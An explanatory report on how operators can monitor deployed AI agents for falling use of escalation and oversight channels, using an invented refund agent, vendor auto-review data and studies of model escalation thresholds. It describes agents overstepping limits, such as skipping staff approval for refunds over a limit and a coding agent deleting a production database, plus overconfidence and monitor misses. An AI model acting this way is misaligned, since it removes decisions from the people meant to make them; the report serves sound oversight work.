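# Monitoring deployed AI agents for declining use of oversight and escalation channels

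## Agents, oversight channels and the two reasons to escalate

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by calling other programs, changing records, sending messages or making payments, using the result of each step to choose the next. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, process invoices and administer computer systems. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's error may already have deleted a record or moved money by the time anyone notices.

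Most deployments keep some way for a person to step in. An oversight channel is any route by which an agent's action or doubt reaches a person or an independent check, before or after the action. An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person through a question, permission request, handoff or report. The escalation rate is the number of escalations divided by the number of times the agent could have escalated. If the rate falls over months of use, the agent may have learned its job, or it may be making decisions that people meant to keep for themselves. The rate can fall in the same way in both cases, so to tell them apart, an operator has to know which channel the agent is using less and why the agent used it in the first place.

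### Enforced channels, discretionary channels and interruptions

Software enforces some channels. When the agent proposes an action, the program around the model blocks it until an answer arrives. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally required the user's approval by default for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the general form, in which the software suspends the agent, registers a pending approval with a higher authority, and resumes the agent only when that authority responds. The authority may be a person, an agent with wider permissions or an external workflow.

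Other channels, usually including questions, handoffs and reports, are discretionary, meaning the agent decides whether to use them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, has one command for declaring that the agent will not proceed and another for asking a quick question. In its example, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one, so the support agent asks a colleague, giving a set of possible answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. The default matters when counting escalations because a question that times out still counts as one, even though no person made a decision.

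Interruptions come from people, who stop the agent, override it or take the task back. This requires time and attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. It also has a separate category for attempts to stop or override an agent that fail to restore human control. Fewer interruptions may mean that the agent needs less correcting, or that people have stopped watching.

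Use of an enforced channel falls for different reasons than use of a discretionary one. The agent does not control whether an enforced permission prompt appears, so if prompts become rarer, either somebody has changed the settings or the agent is taking fewer of the actions that trigger them. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would replace most prompts with a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks actions it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to any interruption.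 A customer who charted approvals per session across such a change would see a steep drop caused by the vendor rather than the agent.

If questions or handoffs fall while the settings and the incoming work stay the same, the agent's own behaviour has changed. This case is harder to monitor, and it is broader than it seems, because many rules that look compulsory exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. To test how much that matters, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and IT operations. Most of the scenarios lacked some input, confirmation or approval that the action needed. With a written instruction to pause in such cases, the models stopped 63% to 83% of the hazardous actions. With a software check in front of each tool, the figure rose to between 87.5% and 91%. The scenarios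 were artificial and some of the models are now old, but the gap appeared in all seven. An agent can still proceed despite a written rule, and how often it does so can change.

### A refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, and it can pay the refund, decline it, ask a member of staff a question or hand the case over. Its instructions let it grant refunds of up to $200 and require staff approval for anything larger. The payment tool does not enforce this limit, so it would carry out a larger refund if the agent requested one. Each request counts as one occasion to escalate. In the first month the agent escalates 12% of requests, or 1,200 cases. Five months later it escalates 5%, or 500.

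### Lack of knowledge and lack of authority

Suppose a customer of the invented shop sends a photo of a receipt with a smudged date. The agent cannot tell whether the purchase falls within the return period, so it asks staff. This is escalation for lack of knowledge. If the agent later learns to find the date from the order number, or learns from earlier replies how staff treat such receipts, it no longer needs to ask, and the drop in escalations does no harm.

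Another customer asks for $450 back because a table arrived broken. The photographs are clear, the order matches, and any member of staff would approve the refund. The agent should still escalate, because the shop has reserved refunds of that size for a person. This is escalation for lack of authority, so even an agent that had judged the last thousand such cases correctly would have to hand over the next one. If the shop wants fewer handoffs, a person there can raise the limit to $500.

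Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw a similar line but divide gaps in knowledge into two kinds. A specification gap is a missing input, and the agent should ask a question that names it. A verification gap is something the agent cannot confirm, and the agent should make one limited check, then hand off if the check fails. An authority gap arises when the next step would make a commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved. They want policy, rather than the model's reading of the request, to define what counts as high impact for each tool. Their reasons are that a model can misjudge what is sensitive, that someone can persuade it to treat a risky step as routine, and that the threshold is often a legal or commercial choice.

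Learning also does not remove every escalation for lack of knowledge. In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah or how much. With experience, the agent might learn which Sarah the user means, but the user has not yet supplied the amount, and an agent that stops asking for it is guessing. A falling rate of questions is therefore a good sign only where the agent now has access to the answers.

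The same number of escalations can come from very different mixes of the two reasons. Suppose that 400 of the hypothetical agent's 1,200 escalations in the first month concerned refunds above the limit, and that 400 such requests still arrive every month.

| Invented refund agent, cases per month | First month | Five months later, if it learned | Five months later, if it skips the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
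| Escalations for lack of knowledge | 800 | 100 | 350 |
| Escalations for lack of authority | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| Refunds above the limit without escalation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Escalation rate | 12% | 5% | 5% |

An agent that bypasses the refund limit may well have learned something too, since it now asks less than half as many questions. But 250 customers a month receive refunds that no member of staff approved. Avoidance is a fall in the use of a channel on cases that still require it, caused by the fact that skipping the channel serves what training or selection rewards. The term does not imply intent.

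So it helps to log the reason for every escalation. The CHAP proposal has the agent attach a category when it declines to proceed, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or an authority boundary. The agent chooses the label, though, and one case can have two reasons. A smudged receipt for a $450 table still needs a person because of the amount, even after the agent has learned to recover the date.

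### What can change in an agent after deployment

An agent may keep the same name but no longer be the same system its operator first tested. Its model version, instructions, stored memory and permission settings can change, and further training can change the model's weights.

A new model version can change the escalation rate even if the agent has learned nothing from the job. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave their seven models no instruction about pausing, the models stopped 51% to 80% of hazardous actions and carried out 25% to 92% of properly authorised ones, depending on the model. Swapping one of these models for another therefore changes how often the agent stops, perhaps by a lot.

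The effects of editing an agent's instructions are hard to predict. The same safety instruction cut GPT-4o's completion of authorised actions from 79% to 4% but raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 71% to 79%. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so GPT-5.4-mini's increase amounts to two cases. GPT-4o's drop, from nineteen cases to one, is too large to attribute to the small sample.

Stored memory consists of notes on past cases that the software shows the model when a similar case comes up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent can go wrong by saving highly rated interactions and letting them steer later decisions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a service agent that comes to associate refunds with good feedback and starts offering them to customers who have not asked. They also tested a coding agent.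 After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54% of requests for harmful code, down from 99%, although its weights had not changed. These were laboratory tests, and refusing harmful code differs from escalating a refund, but the results show that memory alone can change how an agent treats a request it should stop at.

Further training changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on tasks and data they had generated themselves, and all of them scored lower on safety tests afterwards. Where the researchers tracked scores over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, so an operator might not be able to identify a particular day when behaviour changed.

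Users, like vendors, loosen permission settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The work may also change while the agent stays the same. If the invented shop stops selling furniture, fewer requests exceed $200. In its guidance for operators, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, the cloud provider AWS asks teams to trace a change in behaviour to a configuration update, a model update or a shift in the incoming work.

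### Two readings of a falling rate

Operators expect the escalation rate to fall, and they budget for it. The consultancy TCS tells clients that the cost of keeping people in the loop should decline as workflows mature. It expects companies to first reduce handoffs triggered by exceptions and then, deliberately and as confidence grows, mandatory handoffs such as approvals above a threshold. TCS gives no measurements to support this advice. AWS also treats some change as healthy, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. Longer unsupervised work is already common enough to be among the main findings of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

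There is also a safety argument for fewer escalations. Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine prompts, and only 13.6% of them stopped it. The share blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's new classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the company's own data, presented in support of a change to its product, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and commentator Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main point, that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading, but asks for more independent confirmation of how well the classifier resists attack.

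In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, safety researchers Shi and DiFranzo (2026) agree that constantly asking people for approval makes their consent habitual and superficial. But they worry that when people stop checking each step, the checking moves into the software around the agent, where outsiders can see little of it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and the independence of whatever validates the result in 4. The count covers only what developers publish, so undisclosed controls may exist. A good record of a payment can't replace a checkpoint before it, but Shi and DiFranzo fear that companies will treat it as if it could.

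Current guidance also emphasizes rises more than falls. AWS's example of gradual drift is a slowly rising escalation rate, and *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats too many abstentions as the sign of trouble. AWS's method could also detect a fall if configured to, but a fall from 12% to 5% would look like an improvement on a dashboard that treats handoffs as something to minimize.

The two readings are partly compatible because each is right about different cases. Operators reasonably want fewer questions about smudged receipts, but researchers are right to worry if an agent stops referring refunds above the limit to staff while the limit still applies. Which reading fits a given agent is a factual question, and answering it requires a record of what the agent did in the cases it did not escalate.

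Many organisations lack that record. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, sponsored by the security vendor Illumio. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About a quarter had seen an AI system start an action that nobody had approved. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The answers are self-reported, and Illumio gains from alarming ones. Even so, about half of the respondents did not claim to have the kind of record that would show the invented shop its 250 unapproved refunds.

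## Measuring the escalation rate

The hypothetical refund agent escalates 12% of requests. The shop could also divide its 1,200 escalations by the number of conversations, calls to other software, risky actions, or cases that a person had to decide. Each choice gives a different percentage for the same behaviour, and each percentage can change for reasons unrelated to how the agent decides.

### What to divide by

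Customer-service software usually calculates the escalation rate per session. Microsoft defines the rate in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as the share of engaged sessions that end in a handoff. But products count sessions differently. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, Copilot Studio may split one continuing interaction into several sessions, while Omnichannel, the company's contact-centre product, treats it as a single conversation. If the invented shop moved to software that split its 10,000 requests into 12,500 sessions, the same 1,200 escalations would give a rate of 9.6% instead of 12%.

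The count of escalations needs the same care. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* separates handoffs that follow a business rule, handoffs the system did not intend, and handoffs the user requested. It describes the rule-based ones as expected outcomes that need no investigation. That is reasonable for a single handoff, but a fall in their number does need investigation if the rule still applies. User requests belong in a separate count because the customer, not the agent, made the decision. Microsoft also counts a session as escalated whether or not the conversation reaches a member of staff, so the figure can overstate how many cases a person saw. It can also miss cases in which a person was involved. *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points to customers who give up on the agent and contact a person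 through another channel. An operator can find them only by joining records across channels.

A tool call is a smaller unit, a single request from the agent to another program, such as looking up an order or making a payment. Tool calls are easy to count and allow comparisons between agents that do very different work, but their number depends on how the agent goes about a task. If the hypothetical refund agent makes six calls per request, its 1,200 escalations come to 2% of 60,000 calls. If an update leads it to check more records and make twelve calls per request, the rate drops to 1%, even though staff receive as many cases as before.

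An operator can avoid some of this by counting only risky actions. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the boundary of the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may work freely, separates risky actions from the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to go outside it. If a person must approve every crossing, 7.2% of all actions lead to a request, but 100% of risky ones do. A fall in the second figure is much harder to attribute to a harmless cause. However, that figure depends on a fixed definition of risky actions, which the agent should have no say in.

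The last option is to divide by the cases that required a person. Escalation recall is the share of those cases that the agent escalated. For the invented shop's refund limit, recall was 100% in the first month. Five months later, it is still 100% if the agent has learned, but 37.5% if the agent escalates only 150 of the 400 cases that required a person. The escalation rate per request is the same in both scenarios.

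Recall is also the hardest figure to obtain, because it requires facts about cases the agent did not escalate. Payment records provide those facts for the refund limit, but for lack of knowledge, someone has to read closed cases. In the invented version where the agent skips the limit, suppose staff read a random 500 of the 9,250 other requests it settled alone and find ten in which it was guessing. That suggests about 185 such cases in the month. If staff also judge that 250 of the agent's 350 questions were necessary, recall for lack of knowledge is 250 out of 435, or 57%. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 43% to 71%, because the estimate is based on ten cases.

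| Escalations divided by | What the operator has to log | What can move the rate while the agent decides as before |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions or requests | When each one starts and ends, every handoff, and who asked for it | A new rule for splitting sessions, or different incoming work |
| Tool calls | Every call with its own identifier, including rejected calls | More or fewer calls per task |
| Risky actions | The type, size and target of each action, and the current list of risky types | An edit to the list |
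| Cases that required a person | The facts that trigger each rule, and staff judgements on a random sample of unescalated cases | Stricter or more lenient reviewers |

### What the log has to record

A count of prompts is not enough for any of these. Operators need the level of detail described in Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code, where each permission decision produces a record with the outcome, an identifier for the tool call and the source of the decision. The source may be a person who approved once, a person who approved and asked not to be prompted again, a person who refused, a script the customer installed, or the configuration.

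When a user in an interactive session chooses "don't ask again", later calls that match the new rule are labeled as configuration decisions. One click can remove hundreds of future prompts, so the number of recorded human decisions will fall even if the agent keeps proposing the same commands. In sessions that another program runs, the later calls keep the label of the person's original choice, so a company that moved work from interactive to automated sessions could see recorded human approvals rise while people were making fewer of them.

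The configuration label also covers several causes, including company policy, a user's own rules, the current permission mode and inherently safe tools, and the record does not show which one applied. To explain a drop in the escalation rate, an operator therefore needs the separate record that Claude Code makes when the permission mode changes, which lists the old and new modes. Claude Code does not record command details by default, and without them nobody can tell afterwards whether an action was risky.

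Two smaller recording problems can distort the measured rates. Claude Code creates a result record only for calls that ran, so an operator who uses completed calls as the denominator leaves out the ones a person rejected. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, so upgrading to that version or later can lower the apparent refusal rate even if users refuse just as often.

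*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of people who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### Anthropic's usage study

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from its public API, on which customers build their own agents, and from Claude Code. In the API data, Anthropic can see tool calls from thousands of customers but cannot reliably join them into sessions. It sampled 998,481 of these calls at random. In Claude Code, it can follow whole sessions, and it sampled 500,000 sessions, 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

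Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also uses the finding to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

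The explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the tool probably stopped much earlier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers partly replace close review of approval requests with watching the output and interrupting when needed.

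*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate analysis of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent. That share was stable over time. Users also sent a correction after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. An operator who counts only interruptions would miss most of this supervision.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closest to showing that a falling rate is a good sign. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. If people step in less and the results improve, the agent probably needs less help. But the success figure covers only those tasks, and Claude itself rated the sessions' difficulty and judged which had succeeded.

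The study also counted how often the agent stopped on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. By contrast, *SWE-chat* found a much lower share of turns in which the agent stopped to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its post breaks these questions down by task complexity rather than by month, so it offers no evidence on whether the agent asks less over time.

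| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
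| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the last reason for stopping clearly resembles escalation for lack of authority. If Claude Code no longer asked for approval and nothing else changed, its total number of stops would fall by about a ninth, which most operators would take for ordinary variation. Users' reasons for interrupting are just as mixed, since some of them had already got what they wanted.

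On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's proposed explanations are that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Of all sampled calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

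Claude made nearly all of these classifications, judging complexity, human involvement and risk, and grouping the reasons for stopping. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. Outsiders cannot tell how much lower the true figures are, or whether the error is the same for simple and complex tasks, so the size of the gap between 87% and 67% is also uncertain.

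In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic checked a model's labels against automatic records. It found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This is encouraging, but software can verify that a file changed far more easily than that a person was paying attention.

Other limits affect how widely the February figures apply. They cover one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls. Sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that take many steps. Anthropic could not separate real work from tests or see any review that customers did later in their own systems.

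### When the product changes and the agent does not

OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions included 720 that crossed a boundary. In manual mode, each of these would have stopped Codex until a person answered. OpenAI then introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent answers instead. The reviewer approved 713 requests and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The share of actions that reached a person therefore fell from 7.2% to 0.03%, although Codex still requested permission for 7.2% of actions. A change in the agent's behavior can't explain the drop, because the comparison applies both modes to the same actions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the setting, but they report that Codex sessions in general stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often in the new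 mode.

Cursor's figures are easy to misread because they have different denominators. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the company's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 4% covers only the actions that reach the classifier. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that calls on an approved list run immediately and calls that can run in a sandbox do so, both without classifier review. Gomes and McPeak do not give the number of actions behind the 40%, so the two figures do not establish a tenfold fall. The 7% of chats that lead to an interruption is not comparable with either figure, since one chat can contain many actions.

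A similar pair of figures is available for Claude Code's automatic review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the same mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, according to Anthropic. The figures come from different workplaces but could be consistent. If 0.4% of calls were blocked at random and a session contained 25 calls, about one session in ten would include a block.

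The number of permission prompts and the number of checked actions can move in opposite directions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that many users have approved whole families of commands in advance. The automatic mode ignores the broadest of those approvals and sends the commands to its classifier. A user who switches from no prompts to automatic mode still sees almost none, but software now checks actions that previously ran unchecked. For a user who had been approving each command by hand, switching to automatic mode removes human review from nearly every decision.

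How much that second user loses depends on what the automatic reviewer misses. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its user's wishes, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. Anthropic's classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17% of real overreaching actions, though that sample was small (about nine of 52). In most of the misses they examined, Anthropic's engineers found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. They advise against using the mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

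An operator can distinguish these changes by charting the agent's requests, the automatic reviewer's decisions and human decisions separately, and marking the date of every mode change. OpenAI's production monitoring includes the escalation rate, approvals and rejections, user overrides and the commands its reviewer flags most often. If human decisions collapse while the agent's requests hold steady, the product has changed. When the requests also fall, the next step is to check whether the agent's work has changed.

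### When the work changes

Suppose that half of the invented shop's 10,000 requests in the first month are routine and half are unusual. The agent escalates 4% of the routine requests (200) and 20% of the unusual ones (1,000), so its overall escalation rate is 12%. The shop then switches from selling furniture to selling clothes. Five months later it receives 9,375 routine requests, mostly about clothes that do not fit, and 625 unusual ones. The agent still escalates 4% of the routine requests (375) and 20% of the unusual ones (125), but its overall rate is now 5%. The rate fell because the mix of requests changed, even though the agent has not learned anything or started avoiding escalation.

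Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. The operator calculates the current rate for each type of request, then averages those rates using the proportions of the baseline, the fixed earlier period that serves for comparison:

standardised rate = Σ (baseline share of type *k* × current escalation rate for type *k*)

The sum runs over all types of request. For the invented shop it is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%, the same as in the first month, so the whole fall in the unadjusted rate from 12% to 5% came from a change in the mix of requests.

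A change in the mix of requests can also conceal a real decline. Suppose the shop expands into second-hand electronics instead, so that 7,500 of its 10,000 requests are unusual. At the old rates, the agent would escalate 16% of requests. But it now escalates only 3% of the routine requests and 15% of the unusual ones, a quarter less than before in each group. The total is again 1,200 escalations, so the ordinary rate stays at 12%.

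| Invented refund agent | First month | Only the mix changes | The mix hides a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, and share escalated | 5,000 at 4% | 9,375 at 4% | 2,500 at 3% |
| Unusual requests, and share escalated | 5,000 at 20% | 625 at 20% | 7,500 at 15% |
| Escalations | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary rate | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Standardised rate | 12% | 12% | 9% |

A change in the mix of users and tasks probably affected Anthropic's data. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the new users and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work changed the mix. Anthropic did not publish a standardised series, so this explanation remains a guess.

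The choice of types determines how much the correction can remove. Complexity is an obvious candidate, because Claude Code asked more than twice as many questions on the hardest tasks. For coding agents, the person in charge may matter more, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If the types are too broad, the mix of requests within each one can still change. For example, if the "unusual" requests of the invented shop shift from damaged tables to late parcels, the escalation rate within that group can fall without any change in the agent's behaviour. Narrow types produce small groups, whose rates vary more by chance. With only 625 unusual requests, the standardised rate of 12% has a margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way, against 0.4 for the ordinary rate of 5%, so an alarm has to allow for more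 random movement. A type that did not exist in the first month has no baseline share, so the operator has to report it separately until there is enough history to choose a new baseline.

The request type must also come from facts the agent does not control, such as the price, the product and the customer's original message. If the agent sorts its own requests, it can settle an unusual one without escalating it and then label it routine. The missed escalation would have lowered the rate for unusual requests, but it barely changes the rate when counted among thousands of routine ones.

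The standardised rate can stay steady while escalations for one of the two reasons fall and those for the other rise, so requests above the refund limit need to be tracked separately, with an expected escalation rate of 100%. The post on tianpan.co similarly recommends that escalations required by policy stay flat from one release to the next, and it attributes any trend to the routing software rather than the model. That holds where software enforces the rule, but in the invented shop a fall in this rate could come from the agent's own decisions.

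## How an agent decides whether to escalate

If the standardised escalation rate falls by more than chance would explain while the settings and the mix of requests stay the same, the agent is deciding differently which cases to hand over. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model that decision as a comparison between the downside of asking a person and the downside of being wrong.

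### The cost rule

In their model the agent first reaches an answer, such as "pay this refund", and estimates the chance that the answer is right. It can then act on the answer or escalate. Escalating always costs the time of the person who reviews the case. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected cost of acting is

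(1 − *p*) × cost of an error

The agent should escalate when this is more than the cost of a review. Rearranged, the rule is:

escalate when *p* < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. At that value, acting and escalating are equally good, so with any other threshold the agent would choose the worse option in some cases.

Suppose a review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $100 for the invented refund agent. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 10/100, or 0.90. At a 95% chance, acting costs $5 on average, which is less than the review, so the agent should go ahead. At 80%, acting costs $20 on average, so it should escalate.

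Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and it can differ greatly between operators. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review from reviewers' hourly pay and the cost of an error from the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave. In its experiments, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the rule above, that gives a threshold of 0.36, so some of a model's decisions would stand even though they were more likely to be wrong than right.

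The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. Its reviewer is a stronger AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. If the hypothetical shop's staff decide 95% of cases correctly, an escalation costs $10 for the review plus an average of $5 for their errors, and the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. An agent that minimises cost therefore has less reason to consult people who approve almost everything, as most users of Claude Code do with its permission prompts.

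Shaikh traces the idea of escalating uncertain cases to the "reject option", which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. It lets a recognition program decline to classify an input when the classification is too uncertain. Later work on selective prediction examines how accuracy on the accepted cases changes as the program accepts fewer. Researchers studying learning to defer also consider the expert who receives the rejected cases, and they train the predictor and the handover rule together.

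### Three causes of a falling rate

The rule works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives itself a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose instead that every estimate is 0.05 too high. An agent that acts when its estimate reaches 0.90 will then act when the true chance is only 0.85. In general, a constant bias of μ moves the effective threshold from τ to τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction, since an underconfident agent requests unnecessary reviews and an overconfident one makes avoidable errors.

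The agent can also have accurate estimates but use the wrong costs. If it behaves as though a review cost $30, its threshold is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70, and it acts without escalating when its estimate is at least that high. Training that penalises handoffs might cause this.

To compare these causes with real learning, suppose the invented shop receives 9,600 requests a month within its refund limit. In the first month, the agent asks staff about 800 of them. Its chance of being right is 0.87 in 300 of these cases, 0.80 in 400 and 0.60 in 100. In every version, the agent settles the other 8,800 itself, because its chance of being right is far enough above the threshold, and hands over all 400 requests above the refund limit. Staff always decide correctly. In the version where the agent learns, its chance of being right rises to 0.98 in 700 of the 800 doubtful cases.

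| Invented refund agent | First month | It becomes more accurate | It overestimates its accuracy by 0.05 | It treats a review as costing $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right from which it acts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Doubtful cases it escalates | 800 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Overall escalation rate | 12% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Expected errors in the 800 doubtful cases | 0 | 14 | 39 | 119 |
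| Cost of reviews and errors in those cases | $8,000 | $2,400 | $8,900 | $12,900 |

Only the agent that becomes more accurate has learned in the way the shop wants. The agent that treats reviews as too expensive reaches the same 5% rate but costs the shop more than five times as much. Tracking the refund limit separately would not reveal the problem, because every request above the limit still reaches staff and all the errors are in cases the agent settled alone.

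### Thresholds and confidence in eight models

An agent that rarely escalates may be overconfident, or it may treat errors as minor. Its escalation rate alone is not enough to tell which. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two explanations by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then observing whether they escalated.

The study tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The tasks came from records of real human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of tasks, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a check.

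The accuracy signal was a sentence giving the result of a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. For example, the sentence might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model being tested made its prediction, and in the next turn the researchers asked it whether to implement the prediction or escalate. They ran 250 scenarios for most conditions.

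All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their starting rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
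| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the line would still be above 50% if the model were always right. The line is only a rough summary, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. Still, the thresholds differ widely between models, and neither size nor family predicts the differences. GPT-5-nano's threshold is close to the 0.90 that suits the invented shop. If the shop replaced it with GPT-5-mini, from the same family, the threshold would drop by 38 percentage points and the agent would probably ask staff far fewer questions.

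The researchers then removed the accuracy signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model now escalated as often as it had when told that the accuracy was 85%, they recorded its self-estimate as 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions the self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. An operator who checks only average calibration could miss errors of that size.

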